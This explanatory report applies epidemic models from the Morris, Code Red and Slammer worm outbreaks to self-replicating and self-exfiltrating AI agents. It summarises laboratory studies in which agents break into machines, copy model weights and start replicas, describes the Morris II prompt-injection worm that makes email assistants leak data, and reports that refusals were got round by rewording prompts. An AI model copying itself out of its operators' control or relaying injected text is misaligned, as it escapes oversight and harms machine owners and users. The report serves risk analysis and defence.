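# Containing Self-Exfiltrating AI Agents with Lessons from Computer Worm Epidemics

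## Worms, replicating agents and why epidemiology applies to both

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a person's help. A replicating AI agent is a program, directed by a language model, that installs working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies then do the same. Worms have spread on the internet since 1988, and researchers have collected records of their outbreaks and adapted mathematical models of infectious disease to study how fast they spread and what stops them. Most evidence about replicating agents comes from laboratory tests in 2025 and 2026, so the records of worm outbreaks are the closest we have to field data on how quickly such an agent could spread and which defences would slow it.

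### The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a machine at MIT. It infected DEC VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It spread through flaws in common network services, weak passwords, and trusted connections between machines at the same site. The worm destroyed no files, but it overloaded machines by infecting them repeatedly. A new copy checked whether the machine already had one, but Morris apparently feared that administrators would fake a sign of infection, so he made about one copy in seven ignore the result. This rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the same machines until there was no capacity left for users.

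The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. *Computer Security*, a 1989 report by the US General Accounting Office, explains that this figure was an extrapolation rather than a count. People at MIT estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines on their campus, and 6,000 is the same share of the roughly 60,000 computers then believed to be online. But other sites had a different mix of machines, and a Harvard researcher who polled users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Estimates of the size of the field's best-known outbreak therefore differ by a factor of up to six.

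Administrators stopped the worm by hand, disconnecting machines from the network while programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue took captured copies apart to see how it got in. Berkeley released a first set of countermeasures in about twelve hours, and most sites were clean within days. But sites that had cut their mail links to keep the worm out could not receive the instructions for removing it. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up a standing computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, so that nobody would have to improvise the next response.

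### What an AI agent has to copy

The Morris worm was a small program that needed few resources from the machine it infected. An AI agent is larger and needs more. It consists of a trained model and a harness. The model is stored on disk as its weights, a file of numbers that is usually gigabytes in size. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and for large models it requires the graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. The harness is the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and use tools, since a language model on its own only produces text.

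Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, had agents copy themselves between test machines (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). A full copy consisted of the weights (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model they used), the harness, and the prompt that sets the agent its task. They counted an attempt as successful only when the model on the new machine answered requests. This is the right criterion because a model can't spread further unless it is running. A replica is therefore one running copy of a replicating agent. They also tried a stricter test, in which the replica itself had to break into the next machine and set up another replica there. In one run the chain passed through four machines on three continents, and no person stepped in after the first prompt.

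Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies itself out of the environment its operators control. Discussions of AI risk often mention it together with replication, but either can happen without the other. A model that copies itself once to an outside server, and stays there, has exfiltrated itself without starting an outbreak. A criminal can also launch a replicating agent from a rented server, using a model that anyone may download, and that agent could reach thousands of machines without having escaped anyone's control.

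### Three things that go by the name "AI worm"

Writers use "AI worm" for at least three kinds of program, which differ in what travels over the network.

A weight-carrying agent brings its own model along, and each replica runs inference on captured or rented hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI developer Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out that the weights in effect become part of the malicious program. A replica can also download the weights from a public site instead of getting them from its parent, and some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested did this without any suggestion to do so. Once the model is running on the captured machine, no company can withdraw it. But the agent has to move gigabytes of data and find hardware with enough memory. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator built on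 small models and cheap household devices would be slow, with a doubling time of days, and hard to shut down.

Each replica of a remote-model agent does its reasoning with a model hosted elsewhere, typically by a commercial service. A few text files describing the agent's character, aims and memories distinguish it from other agents. For an agent built on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source harness, those files come to about 50 kilobytes. To replicate, the agent gets hold of a server, installs the freely available harness, copies the files across and starts the program. Some people call such agents "personality self-replicators" because they copy their personality but not the model. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would need about 26 hours to send a 119-gigabyte model, but only a fraction of a second to send 50 kilobytes. However, every replica needs continuing access to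 a model and must pay for it unless it finds a free service or steals an account, and a provider that recognises the traffic can refuse to serve it.

An agent can combine the two designs. The research group CleverHans built a worm around a small model that fits on a single machine. Captured computers too weak to run the model send their reasoning tasks to captured computers with GPUs. The weak machines therefore rely on a remote model, but no outside provider can shut it off.

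Morris II, which researchers at Cornell Tech, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit presented in 2024, is a piece of text that spreads between AI email assistants. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes how the text arrives in an email, which an assistant files with the user's other correspondence. When the assistant later draws on that store to write a reply, the text causes the model to leak personal data and to copy the text into the outgoing message, where the next person's assistant picks it up. The researchers showed this only in a controlled environment. Air and colleagues treat Morris II as a separate threat because it travels through assistants that people have already installed and doesn't start running anything on a new machine. It stops spreading wherever a filter blocks it or a more resistant model doesn't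 repeat it.

A worm that AI only helped to write can do no more after release than an ordinary worm, because no model travels with it or directs it. Willison (2026) quotes the security firm Calif Research on WeWorm, a demonstration worm that spreads between phones through calls on the messaging app WeChat. Working with AI, the firm's team found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. With this kind of help, attackers may produce more worms, and sooner, than defenders would otherwise face.

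The discussion below mainly covers weight-carrying and remote-model agents. Like worms, these agents put running copies of themselves on new machines, but they can also change their approach when an attempt fails.

### How an outbreak could begin

A person may release a replicating agent on purpose, as Morris released his worm, or an agent may start copying itself without being told to. Air and colleagues relate this to the distinction between capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) and propensity (whether it tries). Capability is enough for a deliberate release, because the person prompts the agent to replicate.

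The tools for a deliberate release are already public. The open-weight models that completed the Palisade tests are free to download, as are their harnesses. Some of those models often refused the task, but rewording the prompt could get round this, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out. Estimates of the damage this might do are still mostly expert guesswork. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, asked specialists to suppose that the capability was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, though the sample was small. However, Page's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who ranks self-replication, for now, below ransomware, stolen passwords and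 other routine network security problems.

Evidence for the other route is thinner and mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the language models tested attempted to replicate when they controlled a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, even though success on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Unlike a remote-model agent, an agent that tried to take a leading company's model weights with it would face a further obstacle, because those weights are stored on the developer's guarded servers and need expensive hardware to run.

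The distinction also helps in judging objections to the laboratory work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports three criticisms of Zhou and Freeman's study from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system: the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs had explicit orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. The missing passwords weaken the result however an outbreak begins. The explicit orders matter much less for a deliberate release, since an attacker would give the same orders.

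Once the first replicas are running, the same math describes their spread for both routes, but the starting conditions differ. An attacker can start an outbreak from hundreds of machines at once, which gives defenders less time than an outbreak that starts from a single machine. The attacker can also watch what fails, repair the agent and release it again.

Developers' safety policies used to treat replication by itself as a warning sign. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it in 2024 from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint, then dropped it from its thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is consistent with this, as its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.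 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, does address one ingredient of replication, announcing stronger safeguards for a model that can break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

### Why epidemic models fit software

*Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses*, published in 1991 by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM, gave the comparison between software and disease a mathematical basis. Viruses at that time spread mostly on floppy disks and in shared programs, and needed a person to run them. Kephart and White noticed that the standard models of infectious disease contain very little biology. These models divide a population into those who can catch the disease and those who have it, and calculate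 its spread from how often the two groups meet, how often a meeting passes the infection on, and how quickly the infected recover. They can apply to software as well as to living things because they require only that each case can cause further cases, so that the number of new infections depends on how many there are already.

Kephart and White had to change one assumption of the simplest disease models, that everyone meets everyone else, because computer users in 1991 swapped programs with only a few colleagues. They drew the population as a network of machines, with an arrow from one machine to another wherever the first could infect the second. An infected machine passed the virus along its arrows at a certain rate, and users cleaned infected machines at another. Outbreaks died out when the infection rate was below a threshold relative to the cleaning rate, so an imperfect defence could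 prevent an epidemic even though it missed many individual infections. Later worms that picked internet addresses at random fit the original assumption much better than viruses spread by floppy disk had. An agent spreading through a company's internal network may be closer to Kephart and White's network model.

Four quantities carry over from these models to any replicating program: the number of contacts each copy makes in a given time, the chance that a contact succeeds, the number of susceptible machines left, and the speed at which defenders remove copies. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy tries 20 machines a day, a quarter of those are susceptible, and one in five attempts on a susceptible machine succeeds. Each copy then produces one new copy a day. If defenders remove each copy after two days on average, the reproduction number R, the average number of machines that one infected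 machine infects before removal, is 2 and the outbreak grows. If they remove it after one day, R falls to 1 and each copy only replaces itself. Halving the number of contacts, the success rate or the share of susceptible machines would also halve R.

The Morris worm's design largely determined how it could spread. It could infect only two makes of computer, and it had a few ways in and could not find others when administrators closed them. A replicating agent, by contrast, can change its own chances of spreading. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, which suggests that the set of susceptible machines could grow during an outbreak. But an agent that carries its own weights cannot spread to many machines that it could break into, because they lack the memory or processing power to run its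 model.

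## The equations of worm spread, tested on Code Red and Slammer

The simplest model of an epidemic is a single equation with one number to estimate, the growth rate. Two worm outbreaks gave researchers good data to test it on. On 19 July 2001, Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. On 25 January 2003, Slammer (also called Sapphire), which attacked Microsoft's database software, reached more than 90% of susceptible machines within ten minutes. The equation describes the early growth of both outbreaks well but overestimates how fast they grew later.

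### The simple epidemic equation

Suppose that N machines are susceptible and that a share i of them already has the worm, so that i rises from near 0 towards 1 during the outbreak. At the start, each infected machine infects r others per hour. Later, some of its attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and its rate falls to r(1 − i). In a short time dt, the Ni infected machines together infect Ni × r(1 − i) × dt more. Dividing by N and by dt gives the equation:

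di/dt = r i (1 − i)

The left side is the speed at which the infected share rises. It is low at first, when few machines are spreading the worm, highest when half the machines have it, and low again when few targets are left. The solution is an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

i(t) = e^(r(t − T)) / (1 + e^(r(t − T)))

Here e is about 2.718, and T is the time at which half the susceptible machines are infected. Long before T, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every 0.693/r hours. Long after T, the infected share levels off just below 1.

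*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied this equation to Code Red. For simplicity, it assumed that the number of susceptible machines is fixed, that infected machines choose targets at random and all find new victims equally fast, and that nobody cleans the infected machines.

The slow start takes up most of an outbreak. Going from one machine to half of N takes about ln(N)/r hours, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 360,000 susceptible machines and a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, which are roughly Code Red's figures, that comes to 7.1 hours, and reaching the first 10,000 machines takes 5.1 of those hours. Going from 10% to 90% takes only 2.4 hours, so there may be little time left to stop an outbreak once it is obvious.

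For a worm that picks its targets at random, we can calculate r from the worm's design. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32 of them, or about 4.29 billion. Each probe (an attempt to contact one address) therefore had a chance of N/2^32 of reaching a susceptible machine, which gives:

r = probes per second × N / 2^32

This rate is per second, and multiplying it by 3,600 gives the hourly rate. Moore, Shannon and colleagues point out in *Internet Quarantine* that the probe rate and the number of susceptible machines are interchangeable here. A worm with half as many possible victims spreads just as fast if it probes twice as often.

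### Code Red

The first version of Code Red, which appeared about a week before the main outbreak, hardly spread. A mistake in its random number generator made every copy try the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly retried machines that older copies had tried, and infections grew only linearly. On 19 July someone released a corrected version, and growth became exponential. The two versions were otherwise almost identical, which shows how much a worm's growth depends on each copy finding victims that the others haven't.

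In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the outbreak by monitoring a block of unused addresses, 1/256 of all internet addresses, and two smaller networks. An infected machine probing at random would soon hit the block. They counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two probes to machines that didn't exist. At the peak they saw 2,000 new infections a minute.

These counts are less reliable over longer periods. Between 2 and 16 August the researchers saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than 143,000 within the same ten minutes. Internet providers kept giving home and office machines new addresses, so the same machine could be counted many times.

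The two groups estimated the growth rate from different data and got similar answers. Staniford and colleagues used the number of probes arriving each hour at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and found r = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of 23 minutes. Moore and colleagues used their count of infected machines and found that 1.6 per hour fitted reasonably well, a doubling time of 26 minutes.

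The formula for random probing gives a similar result if the probe rate is right. With 360,000 susceptible machines, one probe in about 11,930 finds a victim. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts Code Red's probe rate at about 6 per second, which gives 1.8 new infections per hour. But Moore, Shannon and Brown observed roughly 11 probes per second, which would give 3.3. *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms* assumes fewer than 3, which would give 0.8.

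Code Red's design suggests a rate near 6 probes per second for each copy. Each copy ran 99 probes in parallel, and *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) reports that a probe waited up to 21 seconds for an answer. With no answers at all, a copy would have sent 4.7 probes per second, and quick answers would have raised that somewhat. But published estimates of the probe rate differ by a factor of four, so a growth rate measured from the outbreak itself is more reliable than one calculated from properties such as the probe rate. Replicating agents have had no outbreak to measure, so any estimate of their growth rate has to be calculated.

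Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as programmed, but it survived on machines with wrong clocks and began spreading widely again on 1 August. This time Staniford and colleagues found a growth rate of 0.7 per hour, which means the number of infections doubled about every hour. Since the program was the same, they inferred that the number of susceptible machines had fallen to a little under 40% of the July figure.

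More direct evidence points to a smaller drop. Moore, Shannon and Brown checked random samples of the machines infected in July and found that only about a third had the patch when the worm returned. Code Red still reached about 275,000 addresses on the day it returned. Filters and disconnected servers may also have slowed it. A growth rate combines everything that affects the spread, so we can't tell from a change in it which defence worked.

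### Slammer

Slammer was 404 bytes, about a tenth of Code Red's size, and fit in a single packet. A Code Red copy had to wait for replies from the machines it tried to contact, so network delays limited its speed. A Slammer copy sent itself to one random address after another without waiting, so only the capacity of the infected machine's internet connection limited its speed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each copy sent about 4,000 probes per second on average early in the outbreak. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 (±1) seconds.

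The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses. With 75,000 machines and 4,000 probes per second, the formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds, fairly close to the observed 8.5. The true number of machines was probably higher, because faults in Slammer's random number generator kept some copies from ever probing the monitored addresses. With about 88,000 susceptible machines, the formula gives 8.5 seconds.

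Slammer's growth followed the simple equation for only about the first 40 seconds, according to Weaver and colleagues. After that, copies on the same networks competed for the same connections, and some networks failed under the load. Total probing levelled off at about 55 million per second after three minutes. At the early rate of 4,000 probes per second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million per second, so the average copy had slowed to less than a fifth of that rate. If the worm had started from one machine and kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, as in the simple equation, it would have reached 90% of susceptible machines in under three minutes, but the actual outbreak took up to ten.

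Slammer's traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, though the worm carried no code meant to do damage. Many sites began blocking it within an hour, which relieved their networks but came too late to prevent infections.

Slammer's speed also put less common software at risk. Moore and colleagues note that attackers previously had little reason to target software on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because random probes would seldom find one. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

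### Why some papers give Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes

The Slammer study gives Code Red a "leisurely doubling time of about 37 minutes", but the measured growth rates imply 23 to 26 minutes. The most likely explanation is a missing factor of 0.693. At a growth rate r of 1.6 per hour, the number of infected machines doubles in 0.693/r, or 26 minutes. Without that factor, the result is 1/r, or 37.5 minutes, which is the time the number takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718).

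The Slammer figures appear to contain the same slip. The study equates 7 new infections per minute for each copy with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But 60 seconds divided by 7 is 8.6 seconds, which is again 1/r rather than the doubling time. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to 4.9 infections per minute, while 7 per minute would mean doubling in 5.9 seconds. The machine counts aren't precise enough to show which figure is right, because the higher rate would require about 125,000 susceptible machines, and the researchers say the true number may be well above 75,000.

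The slip doesn't change the conclusion that Slammer was roughly a hundred times faster than Code Red, but it would matter a great deal in a forecast. Over ten hours, an outbreak that doubles every 26 minutes grows by a factor of about nine million, while one that doubles every 37 minutes grows by a factor of about 76,000.

### Removal and the threshold

So far nobody has cleaned any machines. Let b be the number of machines that each copy infects per hour at the start of the outbreak, and let g be the removal rate, the share of infected machines that defenders clean or disconnect per hour. If a cleaned machine can catch the worm again, the equation becomes:

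di/dt = b i (1 − i) − g i

Early in the outbreak, the growth rate r is now b − g instead of b. An infected machine stays infected for 1/g hours on average and infects b others per hour, so the reproduction number R is b/g. The threshold for growth is R = 1, where b equals g.

Above the threshold, an outbreak with reinfection persists. The infected share of machines settles at 1 − 1/R, where new infections balance removals. With R = 2, half the machines are infected at any moment, though which ones are infected changes over time.

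If cleaning also makes a machine immune, the worm gradually runs out of targets. The number of infected machines rises only while the susceptible share is above 1/R, and then falls to zero. With R = 2, about 80% of machines eventually catch the worm. Patching enough machines beforehand prevents an outbreak, because the susceptible share then starts below 1/R.

Code Red combined the two cases. It existed only in memory, so a restart removed it, but the machine could be reinfected until someone installed Microsoft's patch. On 19 July, probing was so heavy that some machines caught the worm during patching. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day in late July, and most of the increase came after the worm had returned. Staniford and colleagues were still seeing a resurgence every month when they wrote their paper.

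The settings Zou and colleagues used to match the Code Red outbreak imply that R started at 16, far above the threshold of 1. To bring R down to 1 by cleaning alone, people would have had to remove each copy within 33 minutes of infection on average, and within about 12 seconds for Slammer. Moore and colleagues argue that thresholds worked out for older computer viruses are of little use against worms, because worms spread many orders of magnitude faster while people clean machines no faster than before.

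That objection is weaker for agents that replicate slowly. If an agent's numbers doubled every three days, defenders would have a little over four days to remove each copy. Human administrators could do that if they were able to find the copies.

### Why small outbreaks die out

These equations treat the number of infected machines as a smooth quantity, which works well for 10,000 machines but badly for three. If R is 2, each copy infects two machines on average, but a particular copy may infect five or none, and the outbreak ends if the first copy infects none.

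*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) describes this early phase as a branching process, in which each infected machine independently infects a random number of others. It shows that a worm is certain to die out only if the average number of machines each one infects is at most 1, the same threshold as before. Above that threshold, a worm may die out or spread widely, and the model gives the probability of each outcome.

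Let q be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants die out. If the copy infects k machines, all k of their lines have to die out too, and the chance of that is q^k. Averaging over the possible values of k gives:

q = p0 + p1 q + p2 q² + p3 q³ + …

where p0 is the chance that a copy infects no machines, p1 the chance that it infects one, and so on. Suppose that every copy makes the same number of random probes before removal and that R is 2. Then p0 is 13.5%, and solving the equation gives q = 20%. One in five such outbreaks would fail although each copy more than replaces itself on average.

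An outbreak is more likely to fail when copies last for different lengths of time. If defenders find copies at random, so that some disappear within minutes and others survive for weeks, q rises to 1/R, or 50% when R is 2. The table shows how outbreaks with the same R can end.

| R | Share infected in the long run, with reinfection | Share ever infected, with immunity | Chance that one copy's line dies out, equal lifetimes | The same, random lifetimes |
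|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 82% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 6% | 33% |

An attacker can avoid most of this risk by starting with more copies, because the outbreak fails only if every copy's line dies out. With R = 2 and random lifetimes, the chance of failure falls from 50% for one copy to about 0.1% for ten. An agent that escaped by itself would more likely start from a single copy, and might fail several times before anyone noticed. Worms that died out early left little to measure, so the historical record is biased toward those that survived.

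Once an outbreak has taken off, chance mostly affects its timing. Rohloff and Başar simulated Code Red several times from one infected machine and got nearly the same curve each time, shifted by up to several hours. When they started with half the machines infected, the runs were practically identical. Their formula implies that the time to infect half the machines has a standard deviation of about 1.28/r when one machine is infected at the start, where r is the growth rate. For Code Red that is 43 minutes, and starting from ten machines reduces it to 11 minutes.

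Such shifts matter to defenders because growth is steep in the middle of the curve. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, Moore, Shannon and colleagues found that after four hours the worm had infected 55% of susceptible machines on average, but up to 80% in the faster runs. A defence designed for the average outbreak would therefore fail regularly. The researchers required a defence to contain Code Red in 95% of runs, and calculated that it would have to react within 20 minutes or two hours, depending on the method.

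Zou and colleagues also ran 100 simulations and found almost no variation, but chance had little effect early in their set-up. Each outbreak started with ten copies, and in the early phase each copy tried to infect a susceptible machine at nearly fixed intervals.

### Congestion and human countermeasures

The number of Code Red probes fell during the last four hours before the worm's programmed stop. The simple equation can't produce a fall because its infected machines never stop spreading the worm. Zou and colleagues explain the fall with a "two-factor" model that adds countermeasures and congestion.

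In their model, people clean infected machines at a steady rate. They also patch or disconnect machines the worm hasn't reached yet, and do so faster as more infections make them aware of the danger. Meanwhile, the infection rate falls as probes overload routers. The rate is b(1 − i)^η, where b is its starting value, i is the share of machines currently spreading the worm, and η, chosen to fit the data, sets the strength of the effect. With the model's value of η = 3, the infection rate is an eighth of its starting value when half the machines are spreading the worm.

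The two-factor model lowers the estimate of how far Code Red spread. For 19:00 UTC on 19 July, the simple equation with Staniford's figures estimates that about 98% of susceptible machines were infected, while the two-factor model estimates roughly 60%, with growth slowing from about the halfway point. If the lower figure is right, many more machines were susceptible than the number infected suggests.

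The fit isn't strong evidence for the exact mixture of causes, because Zou and colleagues chose five settings to match the curve. More than 150,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before the programmed stop, which is separate evidence for countermeasures. Slammer provides better evidence for congestion, because its growth slowed within a minute, before anyone could have responded.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the simple equation always overestimates the spread and the damage. It is therefore better suited to a worst-case estimate than to a forecast. Congestion may also start earlier for an agent that carries its own weights than it did for these worms, because each new copy has to receive gigabytes of data, whereas Code Red needed about 4 kilobytes.

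### Network structure

Kephart and White's network model still suits programs that can't try every address directly, such as an agent inside a company or the email viruses Melissa and Love Bug, which spread through victims' address books. The threshold for these programs depends on the pattern of connections.

The calculation would hardly change if every machine connected to ten others, but real networks have a few hubs that connect to thousands. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that such hubs can drastically lower the threshold. An infection tends to reach hubs early because many connections lead to them, and each infected hub then exposes many other machines. In the idealised networks they studied, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows, so even a weakly infectious program can persist, though on only a small share of machines.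 This could explain why some old computer viruses survived for years without ever becoming common.

Later work gave a rule that applies to any fixed network. It represents the network as a table with a row and a column for every machine, with a 1 wherever two machines connect and a 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step. If b is now the infection rate across a single connection and g is again the removal rate, then early on infection grows at a rate of at most bλ − g. The outbreak therefore dies out quickly if b/g is below 1/λ.

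In a network where every machine has ten connections, λ is 10. If 10,000 machines each connect only to the same central server, the average machine has about two connections, but λ is 100, the square root of 10,000. A defender who used the average would put the threshold at b/g = 1/2, but the outbreak is only sure to die out quickly if b/g is below 1/100.

The rule guarantees only that an outbreak below 1/λ will die out. An outbreak above 1/λ can still die out by chance, especially in a small network. The rule also suggests where protection is most valuable. In this example, removing the central server would stop the spread, while removing any one of the other machines would make almost no difference. In a company, the hubs might be the login and management servers that many other machines trust.

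### Choosing targets better than at random

Code Red probed addresses at random, and nearly 12,000 probes reached no susceptible machine for each one that did. Late in the outbreak, most of the probes that reached a susceptible machine found the worm already there. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared in August 2001, favoured addresses close to its own. Machines on the same network often run the same software, and once the worm got past a company's firewall it could spread quickly inside. Moore, Shannon and colleagues suggest that modellers can approximate this preference for nearby addresses by raising the growth rate, which must then be estimated from observation instead of calculated from the formula.

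A worm can also save time by starting with a prepared list of likely victims, which shortens the slow early phase, or by dividing the search among its copies so they don't repeat work. Staniford and colleagues tested the combined effect in a simulation with 300,000 susceptible machines. A worm ten times as fast as their Code Red-like baseline infected nearly all of them in under an hour. Adding a prepared list and a coordinated search cut that to about 15 minutes. They calculated that a worm with a complete list of targets could finish in under thirty seconds. Slammer, released a few months later, showed no sign of using a list, and its spread was limited by bandwidth.

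The formula with 2^32 is the least useful part of the worm models for replicating agents, because an agent can look up which machines exist, read what it finds on the ones it has already captured, and try only promising targets. It may need dozens of attempts where Code Red needed thousands, but each attempt takes far longer than a single probe. Its growth rate depends mainly on how often its break-ins succeed and how long it takes to get a working copy running after each one.

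## Gaining access and starting a copy: laboratory measurements

To spread, a replicating agent has to find a machine, gain access to it, install a copy of itself and start that copy, which then has to repeat the cycle. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how often agents complete these steps. The strongest agents broke into easy targets almost every time, and most of their failures came when they tried to get the copy running. An agent built on a small model, tested against a more varied set of machines, had more trouble breaking in than copying itself.

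### Two tests of the full cycle

Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials at Palisade Research. In most of them, an agent in one container (a lightweight virtual machine) had to take over a second container and set up a working model there. The target ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw and had no security software. The prompt gave the agent its task and the target's address, but not the flaw.

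The open-weight models in these trials, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models couldn't do that because their weights stay on company servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results show how well a stronger model performs the steps.

The second experiment used the worm that the CleverHans group built around a small model, an unmodified open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated imitation of a company network. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices, and the researchers had planted at least one flaw in each. The worm started with no knowledge of the network and got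 no human help.

The worm was able to change its own code, and sometimes did so after a failed attempt. The researchers therefore didn't rely on its logs alone, and used separate programs to check each machine for signs of a takeover and a running copy. On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4. So it controlled 70% of the network and had copies running on 62%. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8%, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 flaws rather than the 33 machines.)

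### Finding a machine

Neither experiment realistically tested the search for targets. Air and colleagues gave their agents a target's address. The Toronto worm had to explore its network, but every machine had a flaw and could reach every other machine, so each one the worm found was a possible target.

On the internet, a weight-carrying agent would need reachable machines with an exploitable flaw and a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, and that an agent would need a better harness than theirs to find them. More machines are suitable for the Toronto worm, because its copies can also run on weak ones.

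### Gaining access

Palisade's targets were so easy that the results could not distinguish good models from better ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 35 of 36.

A study from Fudan University shows larger differences between models. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers. They built ten servers around each of 30 published flaws in free and open-source software. Every server also ran one or three services with no known flaw, so the agent had to find the vulnerable one. It received only the server's network address and a set of standard security tools, and it succeeded if it could run commands on the server.

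Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and models with greater general capability tended to do better. The strongest models failed mainly because they had inadequate tools or used them wrongly, and less often because they reasoned badly. If that is right, better tools would raise these rates even if the models didn't improve. The study covered only the break-in, and the agents didn't try to copy themselves.

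In the Toronto experiments, the worm correctly identified the target's flaw in 82% of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the agent found the flaw and chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty attack code. In another quarter, it identified the type of flaw but couldn't find the part of the machine that had it. Success also varied by type of target, from 72% for the easiest category of attack to 34% for the hardest. Web applications and Windows machines were among the difficult targets.

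Guan and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as models get better at writing code. Their standard for success is also stricter than spreading requires, since a program can often copy itself to a machine without administrator control. The 44% may therefore underestimate how often the worm could have spread to a machine it attacked.

### Installing and starting the copy

An agent that controls a machine still has to transfer the model, install the software that runs it, and start both the model and the harness. The table shows how far each model got against Palisade's first target. The first three percentage columns exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

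| Model | Took full control | Copied the weights | Working replica | Working replica, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% | 6% |
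| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |

Newer Claude and GPT models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 gained control of every target but left a working replica on only 2 of 36. Claude Opus 4.6 left one on 29 of 36. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights, while Opus 4.5 generally moved them but couldn't get the copied model to answer.

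The open-weight models failed at different points. In the set-up used by Air and colleagues, the agent that broke in had to launch a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller but newer model, launched it in 27 of 28 runs and copied the weights every time, but failed to start the model in 11. Air and colleagues report that failures after the second agent had started usually came from a lack of context or from transfers that timed out, rather than from limits in the model's abilities. A better harness could prevent many of these failures.

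#### What leaving out refusals does to the figures

Leaving out refusals makes sense in a study of capability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could complete the task. But it changes some results a lot. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, so its success rate is 19% if refusals are excluded and 7% if they are counted. Counting refusals lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

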